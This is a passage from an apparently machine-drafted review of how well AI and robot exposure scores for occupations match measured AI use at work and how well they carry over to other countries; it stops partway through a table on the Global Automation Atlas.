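The high correlations at the bottom of the table could arise because language models make similar judgments about language models. This is less likely because Henseke and colleagues' index agrees just as well with the human ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* as with GPT-4's. It is still possible, since the same public discussion of AI may have influenced both people and models. Even the highest correlation, 0.80, leaves about a third of the variation in workers' ranks unexplained.

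The nine models' ratings also agree more closely on the ranking of occupations than on the level of exposure. Their rank correlations with one another are between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranges from less than 0.1% to 38%. An estimate of the percentage of jobs that are "highly exposed" would therefore depend mostly on which model did the rating, so Henseke and colleagues use only the ranks.

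In *How exposed is work to robotics?* (October 2026), Sartor, Seamans and Thompson present an index of 774 occupations' exposure to robots. They identified 16 capabilities that developers want robots to have, such as grasping objects, crossing rough ground and working alongside people, and used a language model to score how closely each relates to the 52 abilities in O*NET. Pile-driver operators are the most exposed, followed by sewing machine operators and hand sewers. Industrial truck operators, who ranked first in Montobbio and colleagues' ranking based on robot patents, are sixth.

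Sartor and colleagues compared their index of exposure to robots with Felten and co-authors' scores for exposure to language models. The rank correlation across 22 broad families of occupations is −0.93. Construction is the family most exposed to robots and least exposed to language models, while computing is among the least exposed to robots and the most exposed to language models.

The contrast with Henseke and colleagues' −0.58 is smaller than it seems, partly because averaging over 22 families smooths out differences between individual occupations, which usually makes a correlation stronger. The method also produces some of the opposition between the two scores, because both are weighted averages over the same list of abilities. The more an occupation depends on physical strength and dexterity, the less weight remains for reading and reasoning. Some jobs need plenty of both. Healthcare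 practitioners, for instance, are close to average on both scores, although robots and language models might each take over a substantial part of their work.

Sartor and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work, because the scores don't account for cost, safety rules or whether today's robots are good enough. They also warn against treating the scores as absolute values because, compared with human raters, the language model ranked the pairs well but got the overall level of the scores wrong.

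The robotics index also shows why a single measure of all automation is a poor test of a rating that covers one technology. Telemarketers rank 772nd out of 774 for exposure to robots. Yet according to official figures that Sampson cites, their number in the United States fell by 61% between 2001 and 2017. This doesn't count against the index, because automating phone sales doesn't require robots. O*NET's question covers robots, software and every other technology, so even a perfect rating of one of them would explain only part of the answers.

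## Does rated exposure to AI match its measured use at work?

Researchers can test ratings of exposure to generative AI more directly than they could test Frey and Osborne's ratings, because newer surveys ask workers about that technology alone. In the most detailed survey, conducted in the United States, Bick and colleagues asked people which of their tasks they use generative AI for, then compared the answers with the main exposure scores and with AI companies' records.

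### Ten tasks per worker

The online survey reaches about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter. Bick and colleagues pooled four rounds, from August 2025 to May 2026, which gave them nearly 14,000 workers with a known occupation.

Thousands of tasks are too many to ask each worker about, so the survey listed only the ten activities that O*NET rates as most important for the worker's occupation. A program identified the occupation from the job title the worker typed in. Workers ticked the activities they regularly do, 4.7 on average. Those who use generative AI at work then ticked the ones it regularly helps them with.

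By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Across the four survey rounds, adoption ranged from 5% among animal caretakers to 87% among computer and information research scientists. Among people who prepare research reports, the adoption rate was 60.7%, the second highest for any task.

Unlike chat records, the survey includes people who don't use AI, so it can show what share of an occupation uses it. Bick and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound because workers may not notice AI that is built into other software. Respondents come from a panel of people who take online surveys for a small payment. The researchers weighted the answers to match official statistics, and their estimate of ChatGPT use agrees with a survey that recruited people by post and included some without internet access. But in an occupation such as building, people who take online surveys may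 still be more comfortable with software than most of their peers.

### Which scores predict use

The table shows how much of the variation in adoption each exposure score explains. Only *GPTs are GPTs* has scores for individual tasks.

| Exposure score | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and co-authors' AI score (2021) | 53% | – |
| *GPTs are GPTs*, broad score | 50% | 44% |
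| *GPTs are GPTs*, middle score | 40% | 34% |
| Webb's AI score | 23% | – |
| *GPTs are GPTs*, narrow score | 5% | 7% |
| Suitability for machine learning (2018) | 1% | – |

Bick and colleagues summarise the range across occupations as 5% to 53%, which leaves out the last row.

Felten's score, which predates ChatGPT and rates abilities instead of tasks, is the best predictor of adoption. The narrow score, which counts only tasks that a language model alone could do in half the time, predicts almost nothing, even though many people use a chatbot without extra software. Espinal Maya's ratings of how much AI could help workers show the same pattern, agreeing closely with Felten's score and the broad score and hardly at all with the narrow one. This suggests that the two best scores mainly predict where AI helps people.

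Sampling error accounts for little of the variation in adoption that the exposure scores leave unexplained. Occupations' adoption rates correlate at about 0.8 from one round to another. With four rounds pooled, a rough correction for this error raises the share of variation that Felten's scores explain only from 53% to about 56%.

The scores are much worse at predicting an individual's use of AI. The 53% refers to differences between occupations' average adoption rates, and many occupations contain both users and non-users. A worker's exact occupation explains only 18% of the variation in who uses AI at work, and Felten's score explains 9%. For a particular worker doing a particular task, the task explains 11% of the variation in use and the broad score explains 3%.

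Taking account of who the worker is raises that figure from 11% to 44%. Some people use AI for much of their work, while others with the same tasks don't use it at all. An index that gives everyone in an occupation the same score can't capture this difference, and age, sex, race and education account for very little of it.

### Where the scores miss

Bick and colleagues used the broad score to predict adoption in each occupation and then looked for the largest errors.

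| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

The figure for construction equipment operators is hard to believe. The comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and at that sample size a rate of 61% has a margin of error of about 21 points. Occupations with the largest sampling errors also tend to show up in a list of the largest misses. The clerical result is more trustworthy because the misses for several similar occupations are in the same direction.

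Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technology skills and less incentive to experiment, and that rules on compliance and confidential data may stop them from using AI. The tasks with unexpectedly low adoption include prescribing treatments, preparing medical documents and checking paperwork for compliance, which gives some support to the explanation about rules. Workers in occupations with unexpectedly high adoption tend to have more freedom over how they work.

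Observed exposure, Anthropic's score based partly on Claude records, ranks customer service representatives and data entry keyers just behind computer programmers. But fewer than a third of workers in either occupation say they use generative AI at work, compared with 81% of programmers.

Both measures could be accurate. The people who use Claude for customer service tasks may have other jobs. A shop owner, for example, might ask it to draft a reply to a complaint. An employer may also have connected AI directly to its enquiry system, so software answers many customers and the remaining staff never use AI themselves. Yin and Ogut similarly argue that an occupation may be hard to see in chat records because its workers lack access to AI or because AI is displacing them.

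The survey results would therefore look the same for a call centre with no AI and one where AI answers half the calls. Low adoption among clerical workers may mean that their exposure scores are wrong, or that the scores are right and AI is replacing their work instead of assisting with it.

### Costs as well as capabilities

An exposure score describes what a worker could gain from AI, but not what stands in the way. Bick and colleagues use a simple model in which a worker adopts AI for a task if:

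Productivity gain > barriers specific to the task + barriers specific to the worker + other barriers

An exposure index would give a medical secretary and a marketing analyst the same score for drafting letters, even if only the analyst uses AI to do it. Suppose AI would let both draft letters 60% faster, and the barriers to using it are measured in the same units. The secretary faces a barrier of 50 from privacy rules and 30 from unfamiliarity with the tools, which together exceed the gain, so the secretary doesn't use AI. The analyst uses it because the same barriers are only 10 and 20.

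Bick and colleagues use the broad score to predict the same adoption rate, 28%, for legal research and for estimating project costs. The actual rates in the survey are 50% for legal research and 11% for estimating project costs.

Some barriers to using AI may fall as people gain experience. Among current users, those who had already used generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation, though early users may have been keener from the start. To account for this, Bick and colleagues also compared workers by how commonly people in general use AI for those workers' other tasks. They estimate that a 10-point rise in AI use for a worker's other tasks raises the chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 points. If this estimate is right, adoption should spread within jobs, and today's gaps between exposure and use may exist partly because workers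 are still learning to use AI.

In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared exposure scores with reported AI use in a representative survey of German employees and found only a weak relationship. Their explanation centres on costs. A model based on exposure alone explained 14% of the variation in adoption across occupations, while one that also included wages, workers' productivity and the cost of using AI explained almost 60%.

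Their argument is that AI can be good at a task and still not be worth using. In simplified form, AI has the advantage if:

AI's output ÷ cost of using AI > worker's output ÷ worker's wage

AI can be equally capable in two offices but worth using in only one. If it drafts 12 letters an hour and costs €30 an hour, including somebody's time to check the results, it produces 0.40 letters per euro. A clerk who drafts 10 letters an hour for €20 produces 0.50 per euro, so the clerk is better value than AI. A solicitor who drafts 10 an hour for €60 produces only 0.17 per euro, so AI is better value than the solicitor.

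This could help explain why clerical workers in the American survey use AI less than the scores predict. It can also change which workers count as affected, since the two German models give substantially different results for about 30% of workers.

Some of the improvement from 14% to 60% comes from the method itself. Lindenlaub and colleagues can't observe what AI costs for each task, so they infer it from the tasks for which workers already use AI. The model therefore uses adoption data to help explain adoption. The 14% also doesn't show that exposure scores work worse in Germany than in the United States, because the German survey dates from 2024, when adoption was at an earlier stage, and the American one ended in May 2026.

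### The case against chat records

Chat records might seem a better guide than surveys to which tasks people do with AI, because they don't depend on memory. Bick and colleagues argue that a task's share of chats is easy to misread. The number of chats about a task is:

Chats = workers who do the task × adoption rate × chats per user

In a hypothetical firm, 400 people write reports and 50 write code. Half of the report writers use AI and have two chats each a week, for a total of 400. Four fifths of the programmers use it and have 20 chats each a week, for a total of 800. Coding accounts for two thirds of the chats, although five times as many people use AI for reports.

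Bick and colleagues compared the survey with records from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot by calculating how AI use divides among 332 work activities in each source.

| Sources compared | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
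| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |

Bick and colleagues emphasise that all the ordinary correlations are below 0.4. The rank correlations are higher because the sources disagree most about a few very common activities. A single activity accounts for 50% to 64% of the disagreement between the survey and each company's records, measured by squared differences. The sources agree moderately well on the order of the other activities.

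Much of the disagreement comes from how programs sort the chats. An O*NET task usually combines an activity with a purpose, such as editing as part of preparing a legal brief. The programs have the text of a conversation but usually not the user's occupation, so they can't always determine the purpose of the editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages are classified under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. In the Copilot data, 23% of use falls under gathering information.

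If a program assigns chats about editing to occupations, it counts editing by lawyers, managers and scientists as the work of editors. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation scores built from chats are probably inaccurate. They extend this criticism to the observed exposure measure, because the wrong tasks could pass its threshold of 100 uses.

The survey is better evidence than chat records of who uses AI, but weaker evidence of what the AI did. The most common use reported in the survey is "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures", with 4.1% of the total, but this activity hardly appears in the chat records. A manager who ticks it might have used AI to write a memo, plan a rota or check a budget. If editing isn't among a lawyer's ten listed tasks, a lawyer who used AI to edit has to tick something broader or leave it out.

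Grouping the 332 activities into nine broad categories removes some of the sorting errors. The survey's correlation then rises to 0.58 with ChatGPT and 0.56 with Claude, but only to 0.20 with Copilot. People who choose Copilot may do different work from people who choose Claude, which may explain part of the remaining disagreement.

### A test with part of the answer built in

The middle score from *GPTs are GPTs* seems to match records of Claude use well. Mouchel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between this score and observed exposure across 756 occupations.

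However, observed exposure counts a task as zero when this same score is below 0.5. If the raters wrongly decided that AI couldn't help with a task, both measures contain the mistake and appear to agree.

Mouchel and colleagues also tested individual tasks, measuring how often a task with recorded use has a higher score than a task without it, counting a tie as half. The result would be 0.5 for a random ordering of tasks and 1 for a perfect one. The middle score gets 0.766 across all 3,391 tasks, but 0.543, barely better than chance, among the 1,863 tasks rated feasible under that score.

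The task counts show where the difference comes from. Of the tasks in the test, 257 have recorded use and 3,134 count as having none. Among those 3,134, the score rates 1,606 as feasible and 1,528 as not feasible. The 1,528 count as unused by definition, so the score wins every comparison with them:

(1,606 × 0.543 + 1,528 × 1) ÷ 3,134 = 0.766

Everything above 0.543 therefore comes from comparisons that the score could not lose.

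The score still has some value, because people seldom use Claude for tasks that the raters scored zero. The American survey provides a separate check, because it asks about tasks regardless of their ratings. Across occupations, the same middle score has a correlation of 0.63 with adoption in the survey, almost identical to the 0.64. The overlap therefore doesn't explain all of the relationship between occupations' scores and use, but the 0.64 is not independent evidence for that relationship.

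The score is weakest at ranking the tasks rated feasible, partly because these tasks can score only 0.5 or 1, which produces many ties. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer language models rate the same tasks and combined their ratings into finer scores, which got 0.64 to 0.67 on the feasible tasks. When they rounded these scores to the old scale, the result was still 0.60 to 0.64. The newer ratings are better, but they still often rank an unused task above a used one.

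Use and exposure can also differ because AI can be useful for a task without halving the time it takes. One version of the new index rated 24% of the tasks with recorded Claude use as unexposed. Many of these tasks involve some drafting, but other work takes up most of the time. A lower threshold would count more of them as exposed. The British index in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), for example, counts a task as exposed if a language model would save at least 25% of the time.

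### How many workers are highly exposed?

The middle score gives half credit to tasks where the time saving depends on extra software. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the score with other amounts of credit and counted the American workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The table also includes the invented clerk from earlier, who would need extra software to halve the time spent on data entry (40% of the job).

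| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Invented clerk's score | Highly exposed workers, 2023 ratings | Highly exposed workers, newer ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 | 0.75 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

With the 2023 ratings, raising the credit increases the number of highly exposed workers from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, or from about 4% of workers to 57%, without any change in what AI can do. The clerk becomes highly exposed once the credit passes 0.375. Many real occupations must also be close to the cut-off, because the count more than triples when the credit rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

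The newer ratings are less sensitive because they classify fewer tasks as needing extra software. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in that class in 2023, while the seven newer models put 12% to 24% there when they were also given news reports, research abstracts and descriptions of the workplace.

Records of use provide little evidence about how much credit is right. As the credit rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the 2023 score's correlation with observed exposure stays between 0.61 and 0.64, while the number of highly exposed workers rises by 51 million. In the survey, the broad score, which gives full credit, predicts adoption better than the middle one, which is some evidence that it ranks occupations better. But even a score that ranks occupations correctly can have an arbitrary cut-off for high exposure.

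Mouchel and colleagues conclude that the credit depends on how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today, a question data cannot settle. This seems right for a headline count. Someone planning a ten-year training programme has good reason to include software that firms have yet to build, but someone estimating how much work AI does this year does not. A claim that AI "exposes" so many million workers means little without the credit and the cut-off used to calculate it.

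### What workers think AI can do

In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic also asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and what share they expected it to be able to do in 12 months. Respondents chose from five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all". Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their Claude use.

People in occupations with higher observed exposure reported that AI could do more of their work, and so did people in occupations with higher theoretical ratings. But workers' estimates were consistently above observed exposure and below the theoretical ratings.

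Respondents' answers were higher than observed exposure, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that they use AI for more than the company's measure captures. The answers don't show this, because respondents were asked what AI could do, not what people use it for. An accountant might think AI could prepare a tax return alone and still prepare every return by hand. Anthropic's other explanations are more convincing. The survey reached people who use AI more than most, and an individual may do only some of the tasks that O*NET lists for the occupation.

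The results also fall below the theoretical ratings because those ratings require only that AI halve the time a task takes. Doing a task "entirely on its own" is a stricter standard and closer to replacement.

The respondents are not typical workers. About 30% have computer or mathematical jobs, 12% are women, and Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five Claude sessions in the period it studied. Respondents with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their work that AI can do about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. They may know of difficulties that newcomers haven't met, or they may have more senior jobs with fewer tasks that suit AI.

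People who hand whole tasks to Claude more often also think AI can do more of their work. They may have learned what it can do by delegating, or they may delegate because they already thought it was capable. Close to six in ten respondents chose a higher band for the following year. Asking the same people again in 2027 would show whether they still put AI's share that high, but not whether their employers had given AI the work.

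### What a test of replacement would need

All these comparisons concern AI use or workers' opinions of what AI could do. An exposure score that predicts use well could still be a poor predictor of how much work AI replaces, as three invented occupations show.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Adoption rate | Replaced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market analysts | 0.8 | 80% | 0.05 |
| Claims clerks | 0.6 | 30% | 0.40 |
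| Care workers | 0.1 | 10% | 0 |

The exposure score and the adoption rate rank the occupations in the same order. But the analysts mostly use AI to check and improve their own work, while the insurer's software settles simple claims before a clerk sees them. A researcher who relied on the adoption rate would conclude that AI had affected the analysts most.

The American survey's definition of adoption makes replacement especially hard to detect, because the rate covers only people who still do a task. Suppose 100 clerks enter data and AI takes over the task completely for 40 of them. If those 40 stop ticking data entry in the survey and 12 of the other 60 use AI to help with it, the adoption rate is 20%, even though AI does the task or helps with it for 52 of the original 100. If AI took over the task for everyone, there would be no adoption rate to calculate.

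Testing for replacement would therefore require asking about hours, as in the survey proposed earlier, for each task on a list made before generative AI arrived. Bick and colleagues could add such questions to their survey, but they would also have to follow people who leave an occupation.

Some replacement would be visible only in employers' records. If a call centre receives 10,000 calls a week and software resolves 3,000 of them, its staff may never hear about those calls. The replaced share would be 0.30 if the 3,000 calls would have taken an employee as long as the others, but 0.15 if they were simple calls that would have taken half the average time. To calculate the share, the employer would need to know how long staff used to spend on each kind of call, as well as how many calls the software handles.

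If researchers measured the share of work that technology had replaced in enough occupations, they could check whether exposure scores published beforehand had predicted those shares. They would need to compare levels as well as rankings.

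## Do measures made for one country hold in others?

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* points out that few countries have a task database as detailed as O*NET. Researchers who study automation elsewhere therefore usually borrow American scores. They convert the scores from the American classification of occupations (SOC) to the international one (ISCO), then weight them by how many people work in each occupation in the country they are studying.

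Applying scores based on American task descriptions to other countries takes little effort and puts every country on the same scale. Researchers can also use the scores to study what happened to jobs in Poland, for example, without a kind of circular reasoning, because changes in Polish jobs can't have influenced the scores. But this approach assumes that people with the same job do the same tasks with the same tools everywhere.

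### Converting the scores

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ISCO SOC Crosswalk process* (2012) documents the official table for converting between the 2008 version of ISCO and the 2010 version of SOC. One international occupation often matches several American ones. For example, ISCO has a single group for heavy truck and bus drivers, while SOC separates truck drivers, city bus drivers and school bus drivers. The scores and employment shares in the example table are invented.

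| American occupation | Score | Share of the group in the United States | Share of the group in another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.8 | 75% | 20% |
| City bus drivers | 0.5 | 10% | 80% |
| School bus drivers | 0.2 | 15% | 0% |

A simple average of the three scores is 0.50. Weighting them by American employment gives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.68. Weighting them by the other country's employment gives 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.56, but a researcher can't calculate that average if the country's labour force survey records only the combined group. When one American occupation matches several international ones, the international occupations all get the same score, even if their work differs.

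The last step is to add up the occupations:

National exposure = Σ (occupation's share of national employment × occupation's score)

When a method gives an occupation the same score in every country, national exposure can differ only because countries have different mixes of occupations. If drivers score 0.68 and farmers score 0.10, a country where 10% of workers are drivers and the rest are farmers has an exposure of 0.16. A country where half are drivers and half are farmers has an exposure of 0.39.

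*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which estimates AI exposure in 141 countries, uses a longer chain of conversions in one of its checks. It converts O*NET's codes to the 2018 version of SOC, then to the 2010 version, then to detailed ISCO occupations and then to broader ISCO groups, taking a simple average at each step. The ranking of countries hardly changed when the paper substituted other exposure indices. However, each of those indices also gave an occupation the same score in every country, so the check couldn't reveal errors caused by that assumption.

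### Different tasks and tools

A measure made for one country may not hold in another, because people in the same occupation can work with different tools. A bookkeeper, for example, may use accounting software in one country and a paper ledger in another. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), which rates how much work people could delegate to AI agents in different countries, cites an earlier example from research on remote work. In 2020, Dingel and Neiman used O*NET to measure which jobs people could do from home. Gottlieb and colleagues found in 2021 that this approach overstated the potential for remote work in poorer countries, where people in the same occupations use fewer digital tools.

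The problem is worst in farming, according to *The Delegation Divide*. Skilled farming, forestry and fishing employ a large share of workers in low-income countries, but only 193 of O*NET's task statements mainly concern this work. The paper therefore repeated its comparison of countries using skill descriptions from ESCO, a European classification of skills and occupations. The slope that measures the divide between countries fell by more than a third, from 7.23 to 4.66. When the paper replaced only the farming tasks, the slope was still 6.92, so most of the change came from other occupations. ESCO is not a neutral standard for low-income countries either, because it describes European work.

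O*NET describes American workplaces in English, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) argues that translating its tasks distorts the results, as does assuming that foreign jobs are equivalent. How much this matters depends on how researchers use the scores. Humlum and Vestergaard, for instance, used the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* to choose which occupations to follow in a study of chatbot adoption in Denmark. A wrong score could lead them to study a less informative occupation, but it wouldn't determine how many of its workers use chatbots.

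The ILO's index rates the tasks in ISCO itself, which avoids part of the conversion problem, but it still gives an occupation the same score in every country.

### Labour-saving patents and European regions

Riccio, Staccioli and Virgillito (2025), in *European regional employment and exposure to labour-saving technical change*, applied the robot patent scores of Montobbio and colleagues to Europe. They converted the scores to ISCO groups, weighting by American employment, and combined them with regional employment from 2011 to 2023. The European data in the analysis come from the EU Labour Force Survey, although the paper's abstract names a survey of earnings as the source.

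Manufacturing labourers have the highest score, 1.00, followed by stationary plant and machine operators (0.95), machinery mechanics (0.77), electrical equipment installers (0.77), and heavy truck and bus drivers (0.75). Cooks score 0.08 and legal professionals score 0.

Riccio and colleagues take the similarity to the American ranking as support for their conversion, but the similarity was almost guaranteed because the European scores are averages of the American ones. Healthcare is an exception, with high exposure in the American results and low in the European ones. Since both studies score nurses and doctors from the same American data, the difference must come from the mix of occupations or from how each study combined them into larger groups, not from different machines in European hospitals.

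Workers in the most exposed quarter of European employment are concentrated in Germany, northern Italy, the Czech Republic and western Poland. Capital cities, southern Italy and most of the United Kingdom have fewer. Exposure largely follows manufacturing, and a region's exposure correlates at 0.79 with manufacturing's share of its employment. Southern Italy scores low partly because it has already lost much of its manufacturing. A low score can therefore mean that the exposed jobs have gone, so the index is a poor guide to how much replacement has already happened.

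In regions with 10% higher exposure, employment growth was about 0.5 percentage points lower over three years, 0.8 lower over five and 1.2 lower over ten. These estimates allow for differences in education, investment, manufacturing and how easily firms could move the region's jobs abroad. On its own, exposure explained only about 2% of the variation in three-year growth.

The link varied widely between groups of regions.

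| Regions | Difference in three-year employment growth for 10% higher exposure |
|---|---|
| Low-wage | −0.8 points |
| High-wage | No clear difference |
| Closely tied to international supply chains | −1.0 points |
| Less closely tied | No clear difference |
| Eastern Europe | −3.5 points |
| Southern Europe | −0.6 points (weak evidence) |
| Core Europe, such as Germany and Sweden | No clear difference |

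The paper's conclusion describes employment in Eastern Europe as more resilient than in Southern Europe, but its estimates show the reverse. The text and appendix also group some countries, including France and Finland, differently, so the comparison between parts of Europe needs particular caution.

Riccio and colleagues write that higher exposure also goes with lower wages, but they don't report an estimate of that link. They use wages only to divide the regions into two groups. The table shows that exposure was more strongly linked to employment where wages were low, which is a different finding.

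The employment results are consistent with robots replacing workers, but other pressures on factories could produce the same pattern. The index of how easily firms could move jobs abroad doesn't measure how much work they moved or how much a region lost to imports. Riccio and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure theoretical exposure and depend on American and European jobs having similar tasks.

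### Growing occupations and exposure to AI

American scores give the opposite result for AI. Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe*, studied 16 European countries from 2011 to 2019 using Webb's patent scores and an early version of Felten and co-authors' scores. They converted the scores to ISCO using simple averages, then measured how each combination of occupation and broad sector changed as a share of its country's employment.

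Moving up 25 places on a 1-to-100 exposure scale was associated with a 2.6% larger employment share on Webb's measure and a 4.3% larger one on Felten's. These are percentages of the share itself, so an occupation with 2% of employment would have ended up with about 2.05% or 2.09%. The estimates showed no clear link between exposure and wages, or between exposure to ordinary software and employment.

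Both AI measures show the same direction of change, although they rank occupations very differently. Livestock farmers rank highest on Webb's measure, while mathematicians and statisticians rank highest on Felten's, and the rank correlation between the two is only 0.20. The paper calls the two rankings quite similar and cites a figure of 0.64, but in its correlation table that figure is the correlation between Webb's AI and software scores.

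Because such different measures agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk in one of them. Still, the positive result comes mainly from professional occupations. Albanesi and colleagues found no clear relationship between exposure and employment among jobs whose workers had low or medium levels of education. Professional work could have grown for reasons unrelated to AI, such as rising demand for health care or a better-educated workforce, and the results for both measures would then partly reflect that growth.

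Albanesi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the growth. Their results also can't show whether total employment rose, because they measure employment shares. If a country's employment falls from 100 to 90 while an exposed occupation keeps its 20 workers, the occupation's share rises from 20% to about 22%. An occupation can also grow while technology replaces some of its work. The results do suggest that the AI of the 2010s had not caused a general decline in exposed occupations by 2019. They don't cover generative AI, which came later.

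The relationship between exposure and employment was positive in most of the 16 countries, but its size varied, and in Greece it was negative on Webb's measure. One explanation is that firms in some countries had adopted more of the technology, so the same American score corresponded to different amounts of use. Consistent with this, the relationship tended to be stronger in countries with higher scores on the EU's index of digital development, with rank correlations of about 0.4. With so few countries, these correlations could easily be due to chance.

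### Using workers' own tasks

*Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) uses workers' reports of what they do instead of assuming identical tasks. The reports come from the survey of adult skills that Arntz and colleagues used, and from similar surveys from the World Bank and China. Together, the surveys cover 53 countries.

The surveys don't ask about O*NET's abilities, on which Felten's AI scores depend. The researchers therefore used American data to estimate how each of 35 abilities relates to workers' answers to 18 questions, such as how often they use spreadsheets, fill in forms or work physically for long periods. They then applied those relationships to workers elsewhere. In simplified form:

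Worker's exposure = average over abilities of (ability's relatedness to AI × need for the ability predicted from the worker's answers)

Two bookkeepers with the same occupation code can now have different scores if only one works with spreadsheets. Across American occupations, the new scores correlate at 0.91 with Felten's originals, so the questions are a reasonable substitute for O*NET there.

Average exposure in the least developed countries was about 0.5 standard deviations below the American average when each occupation kept its American score, and about 0.8 below when scores were based on workers' own tasks. The standard deviation here is the typical spread of scores among American workers. Differences in tasks within occupations accounted for 78% of the variation between countries and the mix of occupations for 31%, minus 9% for the overlap between the two. Earlier studies that gave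 each occupation one score therefore overestimated exposure in poorer countries.

The tasks of managers, professionals and technicians differ most between countries, while clerical workers are the most exposed group in countries at every income level. High-income countries have 26% of the world's workers but 59% of those in the most exposed quarter of jobs.

The researchers also compared two rounds of the surveys in 13 high-income countries. Exposure rose in all except Hungary between the early or mid-2010s and the early 2020s, mainly because tasks changed within occupations. Fixed scores can therefore become outdated even in the country they were made for.

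Lewandowski and colleagues find that computer use at work explains more of the variation in exposure between countries than any other factor. This is partly because the exposure score itself uses questions about email, spreadsheets and programming. If more workers in a country start using computers, both measured computer use and the exposure score rise.

Coverage is weakest where American scores are least reliable. The World Bank surveys cover only cities, so the researchers left out skilled farmers in all countries. TheyEstimated exposure for 55 more countries, which had no task surveys, from national data such as income, education and internet use. This brought the total to 108, but they made no predictions for countries poorer than Kenya. The results also depend on which questions are used. Country averages based only on the questions available in the World Bank surveys had a rank correlation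 of 0.69 with those based on the fullest set.

The method also assumes that an answer means the same thing in every country. If a Kenyan manager and an American manager both use email daily, it predicts the same need for written expression in both jobs. The method does not distinguish replacement from augmentation, which Lewandowski and his co-authors call a key limitation.

### A separate label for each country

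A task may be realistic to automate in one country but not in another. Software can check land titles if a country has a complete digital register, but not if the work depends on finding the right official and knowing which paper records to trust. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) kept O*NET's tasks the same across countries and asked how feasible each would be to automate under local conditions.

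Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's language models, labelled 18,797 tasks in each of 124 countries, which produced 2.33 million labels. The labels covered all kinds of automation, including robots and ordinary software. A task counted as exposed only if available technology could take over a meaningful part of the labour at a cost that made sense for typical employers in that country.

| Label | Share of all labels |
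|---|---|
| Not exposed: no realistic way to automate | 34.5% |
| Not exposed: technology helps but saves little labour | 24.1% |
| Exposed: mainly replacement | 15.3% |
| Exposed: mainly augmentation | 3.8% |
| Exposed: both are plausible and neither dominates | 22.2% |

Among exposed tasks, about 37% are mainly open to replacement, 9% to augmentation and 54% to both. The augmentation figure is low partly because the definition is strict. If a chatbot helps a teacher improve a lesson plan but saves little time, the task counts as unexposed, although the usual definition would count it as augmented. A fair comparison of replacement with assistance using the Atlas would therefore include the 24.1% in the second row.

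The share of tasks exposed ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Using American labels in low-income countries would count 43.2% of all tasks as exposed even though the model rated them as not exposed under local conditions, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries.

The ranking of occupations by exposure varies much less between countries than the level of exposure does. The typical rank correlation with the American ranking is 0.95 in high-income countries and 0.76 in low-income ones. An American index may therefore be good enough to identify the most exposed occupations in Norway and give some guidance in Mali, but it may greatly overstate the share of Mali's work that technology could take over.

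Low-income countries have fewer tasks that technology could replace than high-income countries, but replacement makes up a larger share of their exposure. More than half of their exposed tasks suit software that follows fixed rules, such as a payroll program, compared with about a quarter in high-income countries. Robots and other machines that do physical work account for about 5% of exposed tasks in low-income countries and 25% in high-income ones. AI is central to about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. A study limited to AI would therefore miss most of the automation that the model classified as feasible in the poorest countries.

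### How far to trust the labels

The Atlas contains a language model's ratings, not observed replacement, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge.

For each label, the model received only general instructions, a short description of the task and the name of the country. Everything else had to come from its training data, which probably covered Germany in much more detail than South Sudan. If the data contained little about South Sudan except that it is poor, the model could have rated nearly all tasks there as unexposed without any information about how people do them.

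In 75% of cases, a second language model agreed with the Atlas on whether a task was exposed. If both models had labeled 41% of tasks as exposed at random, they would have agreed 52% of the time. The actual agreement is better than chance but too weak to support confidence in any single label.

Garg and his co-authors also tested whether the country-specific scores help predict firms' use of technology. They fitted a model to all countries except one, predicted technology use in the omitted country, and repeated this for each country. In the World Bank data, they compared the same type of score with and without differences between countries. In the European data, they added a country-specific AI score to a model that already included fixed scores and a measure of readiness for AI.

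| What the scores predicted | Prediction error without country-specific scores | Prediction error with them | Countries with a smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How advanced firms' technology is (World Bank) | 13.1 | 11.4 | 11 of 12 |
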